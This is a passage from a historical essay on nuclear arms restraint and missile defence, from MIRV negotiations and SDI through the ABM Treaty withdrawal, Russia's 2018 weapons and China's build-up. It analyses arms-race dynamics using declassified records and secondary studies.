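The American offer would have let the United States keep making a weapon it had already tested, while preventing the Soviet Union from testing one at all. The Soviet offer would have let the Soviet Union catch up on testing, but the Americans would have had to trust it not to build missiles that they could not count.

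*Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American notes defending the agreements, blame Moscow for the failure, saying it proposed limits that nobody could check without inspectors and then refused inspection. Kieninger concludes that the White House made its own offer to placate Congress, and demanded on-site inspection to make sure Moscow would refuse. Good evidence supports this conclusion. The State Department, Kissinger's own scientific advisers and a presidential committee under John McCloy all thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. An American close to the negotiations told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the delegation had asked only to add a ban on production, and that Washington had refused.

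It is much less certain that Moscow would have accepted a better offer. Senior Soviet officials later told the same American that they believed their government would have agreed to a test ban, even though the United States was ahead. But these were recollections, and the Soviet delegation had not raised MIRVs during the first talks in Helsinki. The White House did not want Moscow to accept, so it never found out whether Moscow would have.

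The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970. Potter (1977) disputes the belief that a verifiable ban was impossible after that, but negotiators never achieved one. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973, on missiles that could lift much heavier loads. That March, Kissinger told the new head of the delegation that equal numbers of equally good MIRVs would make it "a first strike world again". He then tried to persuade Moscow to forgo MIRVs on its land-based missiles while the United States kept them, a position he privately described as so cynical that it embarrassed him. In November 1974, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles each, which was far too high to protect either side's silos.

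### The hold on accuracy

Early MIRVs increased the number of warheads more than they increased the threat to silos. Nitze calculated in 1967 that ten 50-kiloton warheads, roughly what Poseidon would carry, would destroy ten times as many airfields and other unprotected targets as a single ten-megaton warhead, but only 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos. The small warheads had to land closer to silos to destroy them reliably.

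In October 1969 Congress released testimony in which General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, said his service was working on a "hard target killer". Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, asked Nixon for an explanation. On 29 December Nixon assured him that there was no current programme to give MIRVs this capability, and that American forces existed to deter and "not to threaten any nation with a first strike". The White House's *Brooke Letter* (1972), a file of memoranda on the dispute, shows that ten days earlier Packard had told the Air Force to postpone the idea, mainly because it might endanger SALT.

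Congress also restrained the Pentagon. Laird asked for money to make Poseidon more accurate in April 1969 and withdrew the request under Senate pressure. The administration tried again the next year, and Congress removed the funds. In October 1971 Senator James Buckley of New York proposed adding money for warheads that could attack Soviet forces. The Pentagon opposed the proposal because such weapons might give the Soviet Union an incentive to strike first, and the Senate rejected it.

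In his secret planning guidance for fiscal year 1972, Laird similarly told the armed forces not to buy weapons specifically for limiting damage in a large nuclear war. The Pentagon's opposition could have been a show for the Senate, but secret guidance was unlikely to serve that purpose. It is some of the best evidence that the stability argument, or at least the belief that damage limitation was hopeless, affected what the government bought.

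The United States held back from building a special silo-killing warhead, but it steadily improved its ordinary warheads, and its war plans still gave first priority to Soviet missile silos. By August 1972, Kissinger's staff believed that existing forces could destroy more than half of the Soviet Union's 1,600 land-based missiles, and that planned improvements would raise this to almost 70% by 1975.

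The hold weakened as soon as the SALT agreements were signed. On 15 June 1972 Kissinger told a congressional briefing that the search for decisive weapons was destabilising. Laird had by then asked Congress for $20 million to develop larger warheads, without telling the White House. Officials said in public that these would be useful against buried command posts and storage sites, but Kissinger's staff told him that the main purpose was to destroy silos. Their estimates assume that all 1,000 Minuteman missiles carry three warheads:

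| Minuteman force | Soviet silos surviving, out of 1,600 |
|---|---|
| High accuracy, current 170-kiloton warheads | 115 |
| High accuracy, new 500-kiloton warheads | 35 |

"High accuracy" meant that half the warheads would land within 0.075 nautical miles (about 140 metres) of the target, instead of 0.16. A warhead's effectiveness against a hard target rises roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield and the inverse square of its miss distance. Tripling the yield about doubles the effect, while halving the miss distance quadruples it. Most of the gain therefore came from accuracy, and the programme to improve accuracy was already under way.

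The staff doubted that the larger warhead was worth having. They thought that the Soviet Union could still destroy American cities with its submarines, and that the proper answer to a threat against American silos was to protect the missiles rather than threaten Soviet ones. They also thought that both sides would probably acquire the capability eventually.

Brooke wrote to Nixon again that August to ask for a clear restatement of the policy. One White House memorandum advised that the issue be "fuzzed up enough" to deprive Brooke of it. An early draft of the reply promised no programmes that were superfluous, provocative or "of a first strike character". The version that Kennedy sent to Laird's office for signature left out the promise about first-strike programmes (Kennedy 1972, *Senator Brooke's Letter*).

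James Schlesinger, who became defense secretary in 1973, abandoned the ambiguity. He wanted the president to have options for limited nuclear strikes, including strikes on military targets, and began new accuracy programmes that summer. In 1974 he defended them openly before Congress. The United States eventually gave every Minuteman III better guidance and put larger warheads on 300 of them.

### Tracking missile submarines

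The staff had objected that Soviet submarines would survive an attack on silos, but this depended on how well the submarines could hide. From the 1950s the US Navy laid networks of underwater microphones across the approaches to the Atlantic and Pacific. The Soviet missile submarines that entered service in the late 1960s were noisy, and their missiles had a range of only about 2,400 km, so the submarines had to sail past these microphones to threaten the United States. American attack submarines then followed some of them for weeks. In 1978 USS *Batfish* trailed one in the Atlantic for about six weeks, apparently without being heard.

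A government that wanted the Soviet Union to keep a secure second-strike capability would not have tracked its missile submarines. The US Navy could say that it was protecting shipping, and the same microphones and attack submarines would have done that, so the tracking was hard to separate from ordinary naval defence and nearly impossible to limit by treaty. The Soviet Union could not easily tell how often the Americans were following its submarines, although John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling it secrets in the late 1960s, probably helped it find out.

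The Soviet Union responded to American tracking of its submarines by building missiles that could fly more than 7,000 km. From the mid-1970s, this range let its newer submarines stay in Arctic waters close to home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. American sailors had been trying to make Soviet forces less safe, but their tracking led Moscow to make them safer, a result Schelling would have welcomed.

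### What the cases have in common

| Weapon | Decision | Stated reason | Likely main reason | Could the rival check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered cruise missile | United States cancelled it, 1964 | Too provocative | Ballistic missiles did the job better | Partly, but no agreement required it |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Both sides banned them, 1967 | Keeping nuclear weapons out of space | Little military use | Could track satellites but not see inside them |
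| Accurate warheads for destroying silos | United States held back from 1969, reversed by 1974 | Avoiding a first-strike threat | SALT and the Senate, with some concern for stability | Hardly, except by following American debates |
| MIRV | United States deployed it from 1970, Soviet Union from the mid-1970s | Getting past missile defences | More targets covered and an American lead | Flight tests yes, deployed warheads no |
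| Tracking missile submarines | United States pursued it throughout | Protecting shipping and the country | Ability to sink them in war | Very little |

In the two lasting cases of restraint, both countries had better substitutes for the weapons they gave up. The accuracy dispute is more informative because the Air Force wanted the weapon, which was affordable and would probably have worked. Restraint on accuracy lasted only three to five years, depending on whether it ended with Laird's request or Schlesinger's programmes. It relied on a few senators and a negotiation that officials did not want to upset.

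The ability to check compliance explains little about which weapons the superpowers gave up. They banned orbital weapons even though they could not inspect for them, and failed to ban MIRV tests that they could observe. Opponents of a MIRV ban could, however, easily make an offer unacceptable by demanding inspectors.

### Did limiting defence curb offence?

In 1970, some American officials and outside experts predicted that neither side would feel pressure to add missiles once defences were strictly limited, according to the University of Virginia Press.

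The five-year agreement that accompanied the ABM Treaty froze the number of missile launchers but, as the Department of Defense's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* points out, limited neither MIRVs nor warheads. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, put the number of warheads on the permitted missiles at about 5,900 for the United States and 3,700 for the Soviet Union. Both figures look high for the time, since the United States was still installing MIRVs and the Soviet Union had none in service.

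By the early 1980s each side had more than 7,000 warheads. The Americans had 550 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each, some 500 older missiles with one, and about 5,000 warheads at sea. The Soviets had about 150 SS-17s, 308 SS-18s and 330 SS-19s. A table reproduced by Leitenberg lists four warheads on each SS-17, up to ten on each SS-18 and six on most SS-19s, which makes some 5,600 warheads, not counting those on older missiles and submarines.

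The simplest form of the prediction was wrong. Both sides agreed to have almost no missile defence but went on adding warheads for a decade. If the United States had wanted MIRVs only to overwhelm Soviet interceptors, it could have stopped deploying them in 1972. Richard Garwin, who had campaigned against missile defence, recalled that "we did not really consider giving them up" when the treaty removed the threat.

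Wohlstetter attacked the broader action–reaction theory in two articles in *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He tested the claim that planners overestimate the enemy and build too much by comparing American defense secretaries' forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers in the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The forecasts had usually been too low, and often even the high end of their range was too low. American spending on strategic forces had also fallen in real terms since its earlier peak.

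These findings undermine any claim that exaggerated fears drove the whole competition. They do less to weaken McNamara's own example, because the Pentagon had prepared for a large Soviet missile defence that never appeared. Spending and launcher numbers also don't capture the effect of MIRVs, which let the United States multiply the warheads aimed at the Soviet Union while keeping 1,054 land-based launchers and spending less than before.

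*The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, found no case in which American restraint led a rival to show restraint. Many of the former officials interviewed for it cited Harold Brown, who as President Carter's defense secretary said of the Soviet Union, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The number of Soviet land-based missiles did rise from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT I talks, while the American number stayed the same, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

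The United States, however, was not cutting warheads. It was already deploying MIRVs when it signed the treaty, so Soviet leaders never had the chance to respond to American restraint on warheads. American actions after 1972 also cannot fully explain the Soviet programme, because the CIA had seen the first signs of it in 1969. The treaty came too late to prevent either programme, so it is a poor test of what would have happened if it had come first.

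Trachtenberg and colleagues do not deny that the two sides influenced each other, but they dispute that the United States led and the Soviet Union followed. They cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which found that Moscow responded to advances in American technology but that the number of weapons it built depended more on the needs of its arms industry. This seems a better description than either slogan, and it fits MIRV well. American tests gave Soviet designers a technology to match, and Soviet factories then built more MIRVed missiles than any American decision required.

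Even the limited defences the treaty allowed led to some building of offensive weapons. Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, which entered service in 1982 and fitted its Polaris submarine missiles with decoys and hardened warheads to get past the interceptors around Moscow. The United States could overwhelm those interceptors with the warheads of one submarine, but Britain could not be sure of doing so with its small force. If the Soviet Union had been free to defend dozens of cities, Britain would have needed a much larger programme, and the superpowers might well have built more warheads than they did.

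## Missile defence returns and the treaty ends, 1983–2002

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan ended a televised defence of his military budget by asking American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", as Time's *Reagan for the Defense* reported. The following year his administration set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars, to research defences against ballistic missiles.

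Reagan's case for missile defence was partly moral. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) accepted that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than thirty years. But carrying out the threat would mean killing millions of people after deterrence had failed. He asked what would follow if people's security "did not rest upon the threat of instant U.S. retaliation" (official brochure, reproduced in Reagan Library, 2025).

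This argument was awkward for Reagan's officials, because the United States and its allies would depend on retaliation for many more years. In the White House directive *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (May 1985), Reagan told them not to question the morality of existing deterrence, which he called "both necessary and moral". They were instead to base their case mainly on stability, arguing that accurate Soviet missiles threatened American silos, Soviet defences were improving, and mutual vulnerability might not last.

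SDI researchers hoped to attack missiles at every stage of flight. The most valuable stage was the boost phase, the first few minutes, when a missile's engines are burning brightly and it still carries all its warheads and decoys. Destroying the missile then would remove them all at once and largely solve the decoy problem that had troubled Nike-X. But a weapon has to be close to the missile field to strike so early, which in practice meant putting it in orbit. The researchers studied lasers, other beams and small homing rockets fired from satellites.

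### Nitze's criteria

Reagan also wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, wrote in February 1985 that SDI and deep cuts were both "articles of faith" with the president, and that the bureaucracy could not explain how the two fitted together. Soviet officials were arguing that SDI would force them to build more missiles, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

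Paul Nitze, by then an adviser to Secretary of State George Shultz, proposed that the two sides first make radical cuts in offensive weapons, then add non-nuclear defences together, and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. The middle stage was the difficult one, because an incomplete defence most helps the side that strikes first.

In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, Nitze set conditions for any deployment. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, lists three: a defence had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding to it had to cost less than defeating the addition. Reagan's directive adopted survivability and marginal cost as official policy and explained what each was for:

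- Survivability protects crisis stability. If an enemy can easily destroy the defence, it has a reason to strike first in a crisis. Nitze warned that such defences would be "tempting targets", in a remark reported by Time.
- Marginal cost protects arms-race stability. If an extra warhead costs more than the extra defence needed to stop it, the enemy has a reason not to build the warhead.

Nitze's cost test let engineers and accountants judge whether a particular design passed or failed, whereas McNamara's argument had relied on a prediction about Soviet behaviour. But a design could pass the test and still provoke a Soviet response, because Soviet leaders might spend heavily to restore their ability to retaliate, as McNamara had expected.

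In December 1986 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger briefed Reagan on a missile defence design whose first phase might begin in 1993. *Memorandum From William Tobey and Steven Steiner of the National Security Council* describes 210 satellites carrying ten interceptors each, with up to 1,000 more interceptors on the ground, at a cost of $32–60 billion.

Satellites in low orbit spend most of their time out of reach of any one missile field. Suppose a tenth of them are within reach at a given moment and every interceptor hits. For each missile the Soviet Union adds at that field, the United States needs one more satellite carrying ten interceptors. To pass the cost test, building and launching that satellite would have to cost less than one Soviet missile.

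Tobey and Steiner also seriously doubted that the satellites would survive an attack. Weinberger's office had addressed the question in half a page, arguing that the Soviet Union had only 32 missile-defence interceptors and 20 anti-satellite interceptors to fire at them. The office had not considered ballistic missiles reprogrammed to hit objects in orbit, spare interceptors, or a large laser at the Soviet test range of Sary Shagan.

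Weinberger wanted to replace the criteria with a single test, whether the first phase was "an integral part of the whole system". Almost any first phase could pass, since the result depended on what the government said it would build later. Tobey and Steiner thought Weinberger's complaint about the cost test was fair, because comparing one interceptor with one warhead ignored the fixed costs that the first satellites would have to bear. But they advised keeping the criteria, which had protected SDI from the charge that it was destabilising. They had already removed specific cost comparisons from policy guidance as a compromise.

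Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defence, claimed that Nitze's criteria were meant to kill SDI. General William Burns, who had served under Nitze, replied that they were a way to kill an early and imprudent deployment. The relative cost of countermeasures was also disputed. A Soviet source estimated that they would cost 1–2% as much as SDI. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* called this estimate extreme and argued that countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics alleged.

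When Reagan's advisers met in February 1987, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Chiefs did not know enough to choose a system for 1993, and Weinberger agreed (State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987)). The criteria made early deployment harder to justify, but the main obstacle was that no system was ready.

### A new reading of the treaty

The American negotiators of the ABM Treaty had understood its ban on testing space-based defences to include lasers. In 1985 Weinberger hired Philip Kunsberg, a former New York prosecutor, to review the text. Kunsberg concluded that the ban did not cover systems based on "other physical principles" than those known in 1972. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, came to support this "broad" reading, at least for development and testing.

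The argument for the broad reading started from the agreed statement in which the parties had promised to discuss limits on future systems such as lasers. According to the CIA's *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), this statement would be superfluous if the treaty's definition of an ABM system already covered lasers. Supporters of the broad reading concluded that the definition, and the ban on space-based systems that relied on it, covered only interceptors, launchers and radars. But the statement had a purpose under the traditional, "narrow" reading too, because it stopped either side from deploying the land-based lasers that the treaty let them test. Garthoff's word "currently" in the definition also counted against the broad reading.

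In October 1985 Reagan decided that the broad reading was legally justified but that SDI would keep to the narrow one. This did little to restrict the programme at the time. According to an internal paper published by the Office of the Historian, the whole $26 billion, five-year research plan could be carried out under the narrow reading.

By February 1987 Weinberger wanted to use the broad reading. He complained that the narrow reading would require an upcoming space test to aim for a near miss instead of a hit. Reagan asked why they could not restructure the programme without telling Congress. Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, warned that Congress might respond by cutting SDI's funding.

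That March, Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, reported that the Senate had understood in 1972 that it was approving a ban on developing such systems. He said the record showed this "beyond a reasonable doubt", and accused Sofaer of leaving out key testimony (Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*). Three of the treaty's negotiators also criticised Sofaer's work, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*, and the 1988 defence bill required congressional approval for any reinterpretation. In 1988 the Senate attached a condition on treaty interpretation when it approved another arms treaty. Biden and Ritch, a senator and a committee aide who took part, judged that the condition decisively repudiated the administration's theory. Burr notes that the broad reading nevertheless remained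 official policy until the Clinton administration dropped it.

The Soviet Union had broken the treaty by building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, instead of on the country's edge as the treaty required. Washington complained in 1983, while the radar was still unfinished, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and promised to dismantle it. The negotiators' decision to concentrate on large radars had worked as intended.

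### Reykjavik

Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met at Reykjavik in Iceland on 11–12 October 1986. Their last written proposals, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986), were remarkably close:

| | Soviet proposal | American proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the ABM Treaty | Neither side for ten years | Neither side for ten years |
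| Testing space-based defences | Only in laboratories | Whatever the treaty permits |
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic offensive arms | Halve strategic offensive arms |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all strategic offensive arms | Eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles |
| After ten years | Negotiate the next step | Either side may deploy defences |

Gorbachev noticed that the American text did not mention laboratories and asked whether this was deliberate. Reagan said it was, according to the American record (Office of the Historian). On the broad reading, "whatever the treaty permits" would have included testing lasers in orbit.

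Reagan could not see why anyone would object to a missile defence once all the missiles were gone. He wanted it as insurance in case somebody built them again, and offered to share it. Gorbachev was more worried about the ten years of cuts. Deep cuts make each side more sensitive to the other's defences, because a defence able to stop 500 warheads would barely matter against 10,000 but would stop half of an arsenal of 1,000.

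Gorbachev insisted that SDI could continue through laboratory research. Shultz said afterwards that the Soviet aim was to kill the programme. Reagan wrote in his diary, as quoted by Klein, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell."

The two sides may have been closer than they realised. Soon after the summit the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov said that Moscow would accept the narrow American reading if Washington would abide by it (the State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*). Reagan's policy already required the United States to do so. Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist, suggested to Nitze that they set numerical limits below which testing would be unrestricted. In April 1987 Gorbachev proposed that experts agree on a list of devices to keep out of space. Weinberger opposed any such talks because they would imply that the United States was prepared to prohibit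 something.

The larger agreement might have failed even with a deal on testing. In February 1987 Shultz still supported the Reykjavik proposal, but he told Reagan that a world without ballistic missiles would need stronger conventional forces and much more defence spending.

### What the Soviet Union considered and funded

Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. Soviet leaders immediately accused Reagan of trying to weaken their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. American intelligence analysts believed much the same about Soviet defences, which they expected to be most useful against a "degraded" American retaliation.

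A commission under Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry still wanted a programme to match SDI, and in July 1985 the government approved two large packages of research, one on ground-based defences and the other on space weapons. They were meant to create a technical base by 1995 in case the government decided to deploy a defence. Most of the projects predated the packages. Podvig finds that worries about stability played essentially no part, because the industry did not normally consider them when making decisions.

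One of these projects was Skif, a laser meant to attack satellites from orbit. The industry hurried to launch a demonstration model without a working weapon. After Reykjavik, the project embarrassed a government that was trying to ban space weapons, and in February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The spacecraft was launched that May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

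Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo had asked for ways to defeat an American defence instead of copying it. The resulting plans included:

- engines that burned out sooner, leaving less time for an attack in the boost phase;
- heat-absorbing coatings and rotating missiles, to spread the heat of a laser;
- new decoys and gliding warheads;
- missiles with several second stages (eight on the large SS-18), so that one missile would become eight targets while still under power;
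- interceptors launched from the ground or from aircraft to destroy the American satellites.

Most of these countermeasures used proven technology and were fairly cheap. They could also wait for the next generation of Soviet missiles in the mid-1990s, so the Soviet government did not have to pay for them unless the Americans went ahead with SDI. It deployed none of the missile countermeasures at the time. Podvig argues that having the plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to cut their forces without first stopping SDI. In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped making an agreement on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI, and that December he signed the treaty eliminating those missiles.

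Podvig concludes that SDI hindered arms control and added little to the Soviet economic burden. Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, believes in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that the programme played some part in ending the Cold War. Kataev's papers do not rule this out, because they are better evidence on budgets and weapons than on Gorbachev's state of mind. They do show that Soviet planners expected to defeat SDI in the two ways Nitze had warned about, by attacking the satellites and by countering them cheaply.

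### Anti-satellite weapons

In August 1983 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing anti-satellite weapons and proposed a treaty banning weapons in space. Podvig traces both moves to earlier Soviet efforts and to campaigning by scientists rather than to SDI.

The United States was developing a small missile that an F-15 fighter could launch at satellites in low orbit. The Air Force test-launched it twice in 1984 without a target. Two weeks after the second test, the Soviet government approved a similar weapon for the MiG-31. On 13 September 1985 the American missile destroyed a satellite. Congress then barred further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union kept to its own halt on such tests. The Air Force aimed the missile's sensor at stars in later tests, and gave up the programme in 1988.

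The two governments had signed no agreement, but each refrained from hitting satellites as long as the other also refrained. Schelling had expected such understandings to be simple and easy to observe, as this one was. It was also unequal, because the Soviet Union already had a tested anti-satellite weapon in service and could more easily pause. In the United States, Congress imposed the restraint on an administration that suspected Moscow of using anti-satellite limits to block SDI.

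Development continued despite the understanding. Soviet diplomats tried in 1989 and 1990 to cancel an improved interceptor, but the industry argued that the country would need it against American defence satellites. The interceptor entered service in April 1991. Soviet engineers also flew a new anti-satellite interceptor on a suborbital path in November 1990.

### From amendment to withdrawal

By the end of the century the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI without producing a working system, according to the Center for History and New Media. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and American officials were increasingly worried about smaller states. In August 1998 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan.

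The treaty did not restrict defences against shorter-range missiles, but it set no line between these and longer-range ones. In 1997 the United States and Russia agreed on one. Russia ratified the agreement in 2000, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate, as the Arms Control Association notes. In 1999 Clinton proposed amending the treaty to allow a limited national defence against new nuclear states. Russia did not agree, and in September 2000, after two of three interception tests had failed, Clinton left the decision on deployment to the next president.

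George W. Bush announced on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty. His administration gave several reasons:

- The treaty belonged to a hostile relationship that had ended, and the two countries no longer needed to base their relations on the ability to destroy each other.
- The danger now came from terrorists and "rogue states". Officials pointed especially to Iraq and North Korea as possible owners of long-range missiles.
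- The treaty prevented the United States from developing a defence against them. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said it was so restrictive that nearly any test beyond ground-based systems broke it. The Pentagon wanted to use other radars in its tests, put interceptors in Alaska and develop a laser in space.
- These new threats jeopardised American "supreme interests", the treaty's legal ground for withdrawal.

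The third reason described the treaty accurately, but it does not show that withdrawal was the only remedy. Bush had promised during his campaign to offer Russia amendments first, but his administration never proposed any. A month before the announcement, Burr cited reports that the two governments were close to a deal that would allow more tests and leave the treaty in place for the time being. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made homeland defence more politically urgent, but no missile defence would have stopped the airliners used in them.

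President Vladimir Putin called the US decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Russia then announced that it would no longer abide by START II, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. That 1993 agreement would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. Russia's response fits the action–reaction argument, although it also had a financial reason to keep its old multi-warhead missiles instead of buying more single-warhead ones. Putin and President George W. Bush had still agreed in May to reduce each country's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 2012.

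In 1972 the United States accepted limits on its missile defences in return for limits on Soviet defences, which it feared. By 2001 Russia could hardly have afforded to defend its whole territory, so limiting its defences was worth much less to the United States. The argument that the treaty preserved stability had also weakened, because a few dozen American interceptors could not stop an attack by thousands of Russian warheads. A leader could therefore have supported leaving the treaty whether they cared about stability or wanted an advantage.

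American leaders from McNamara onwards had not accepted vulnerability to a small nuclear power as they had to the Soviet Union. The threat of retaliation might well deter North Korea from attacking, but some supporters of missile defence feared that even a few North Korean missiles could deter the United States from intervening in a war in Asia. A defence against those missiles would leave the United States free to act. It could also matter a great deal to China, which had only about 20 missiles able to reach the United States. China was not a party to the treaty and had no part in negotiating its future.

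## After the ABM Treaty, 2002–2026

The United States built only a small missile defence after leaving the ABM Treaty in June 2002, which suggests that the treaty had not been holding back a large one. It installed the first interceptor in a silo at Fort Greely, Alaska, in 2004. By the end of 2017 it had 40 interceptors there and four at Vandenberg in California, fewer than half the 100 that the treaty had allowed at one site.

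The treaty's bans on nationwide and sea-based defences had mattered more than its limit on numbers. The Alaskan interceptors are meant to cover the whole country, and in 2020 a US Navy destroyer shot down a target resembling a long-range missile. The physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego point out in War on the Rocks that the test was scripted and used a simple target under favourable conditions.

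Successive administrations said the interceptors were meant for North Korea and possibly Iran, and that the threat of retaliation would deter Russia and China. Congress wrote this policy into law in 2019. The interceptors' unreliability and the cost of a larger force explain the policy more simply than restraint for the sake of stability, although that could also have been the reason. The interceptors hit their targets in only a little over half of their tests, so the defenders would fire several at each warhead. At four per warhead, 44 interceptors can engage 11 warheads. A much larger force would have cost a great deal, and Russia could still have overwhelmed it.

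### Putin's new weapons

On 1 March 2018 President Putin presented a set of new strategic weapons to the Russian parliament. He said Russia was creating them "in response to the unilateral withdrawal" of the United States from the ABM Treaty and its deployment of missile defences (transcript in acts.co.za's *Russia to the US* (2018)).

| Weapon | How it would get past a defence | Other reasons to build it |
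|---|---|---|
| Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile | Carries many warheads and decoys, and can approach from the south | Replaces ageing Soviet missiles built in Ukraine |
| Avangard, a gliding warhead | Manoeuvres in the upper atmosphere, below interceptors that work in space | Soviet engineers had begun work on gliders in the 1980s |
| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Flies low and takes an indirect route | Few, since ballistic missiles are faster |
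| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Travels under water | Few, for the same reason |
| Kinzhal, a missile launched from aircraft | Is fast and can manoeuvre | Attacking targets in Europe |

American missile defences in 2018 could not have stopped Russia's roughly 1,500 deployed warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* explains that Moscow worried that American nuclear forces, better defences and accurate conventional weapons might together threaten its ability to retaliate. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* stresses domestic politics, because Putin faced a presidential election on 18 March and had little else to offer voters. He was also addressing Western governments. In remarks reported by TASS's *Putin points to failure of West's arms race policy* (2018), he said that attempts to restrain Russia had failed and told them to listen now.

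Burevestnik and Poseidon are the best evidence that missile defence mattered to Russia. The United States had cancelled Project Pluto, a cruise missile similar to Burevestnik, once it had reliable ballistic missiles. A slow weapon that goes around or under a defence makes sense mainly to a government that thinks its ballistic missiles may one day fail to get through. Russia's years of spending on both weapons are stronger evidence of that concern than speeches are.

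The American withdrawal from the treaty cannot have been the only reason Russia developed new weapons. Soviet planners had listed gliding warheads among their possible countermeasures after the Reykjavik summit, when the treaty was still in force. After the withdrawal, Russia kept its arsenal at about the level it had agreed with the United States and bought a few unusual weapons as insurance against a missile defence that did not yet exist.

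### China's larger arsenal

China kept its nuclear arsenal small for decades. Its leaders thought a few missiles were enough to deter an attack, and in 1964 they had promised never to use nuclear weapons first. By the 1990s at the latest, China could have afforded many more missiles, and no treaty limited how many it built, so this was a case of restraint.

China stopped keeping its nuclear arsenal small around 2020. In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite photographs found about 300 new missile silos under construction in northern China. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the current American missile-defence programme, told senators in April 2026 that China was building hundreds of new solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles and had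 tested a fractional-orbit weapon like the one the Soviet Union kept until 1983 (Guetlein (2026), in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*).

A small missile defence matters much more to a small nuclear power than to a large one. Suppose that China had 20 warheads able to reach the United States and that an American first strike destroyed 80% of them. Four would survive, and if the 44 American interceptors could stop 11 warheads, none would arrive. For ten warheads to arrive, 21 would have to survive the first strike, so China would need 105 to begin with. Without the defence it would need only 50. If the first strike destroyed 95%, China would need 420 warheads with the defence and 200 without it.

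In both cases the defence roughly doubles the number China needs. The assumed success of the first strike has a larger effect, raising that number fourfold. A Chinese planner should therefore worry about American missiles and the sensors that guide them at least as much as about interceptors. On these figures, the Alaskan force alone does not appear to justify 1,000 warheads, although someone who reasons as McNamara did would prepare for the defence the United States might have in ten or twenty years.

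The timing counts against missile defence as the main cause of China's nuclear build-up. China had earlier responded by deploying mobile missiles and putting several warheads on some older ones, but the rapid growth began almost two decades after the American withdrawal. David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that the build-up serves China's wish to expand its power at America's expense. That fits the timing better, because relations between the two countries had worsened sharply by 2020. But a government that expects a confrontation over Taiwan also has more reason to care whether its retaliation would get through missile defences, so both explanations may be right. The Chinese government has published almost nothing that would settle the matter.

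### Conventional warheads on Trident

In 2006 the Bush administration asked Congress for money to put conventional warheads on two of the 24 Trident missiles carried by each American missile submarine. This would have let the president strike a terrorist leader, or a missile being prepared for launch, anywhere in the world within about an hour.

The submarine's other 22 missiles would still carry nuclear warheads, and Russia could not tell from radar which kind of Trident had been launched. That May, Putin warned that launching a conventional one might provoke a full-scale nuclear response. Members of Congress had the same worry. They refused most of the funding in 2006. The next year they refused all funding for the Trident plan and put $100 million into research on other fast conventional weapons.

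Congress's rejection of this change to an existing missile is one of the clearest cases of restraint for the sake of crisis stability. The change would have cost little by Pentagon standards, the armed forces wanted it, and Russia had offered nothing in return. Congress also went against some expert advice. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the risk of a misunderstanding was low and that the weapon was worth having.

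Congress could more easily refuse to fund conventional warheads for Trident missiles because there were alternatives. It went on to fund conventional gliding missiles for destroyers and attack submarines, which create less confusion because they carry no nuclear ballistic missiles. But Congress did not consistently reject weapons that could cause such confusion. It later paid for a low-yield nuclear warhead for Trident, which the Navy deployed around the end of 2019, although a Russian radar operator could not distinguish it from a high-yield one.

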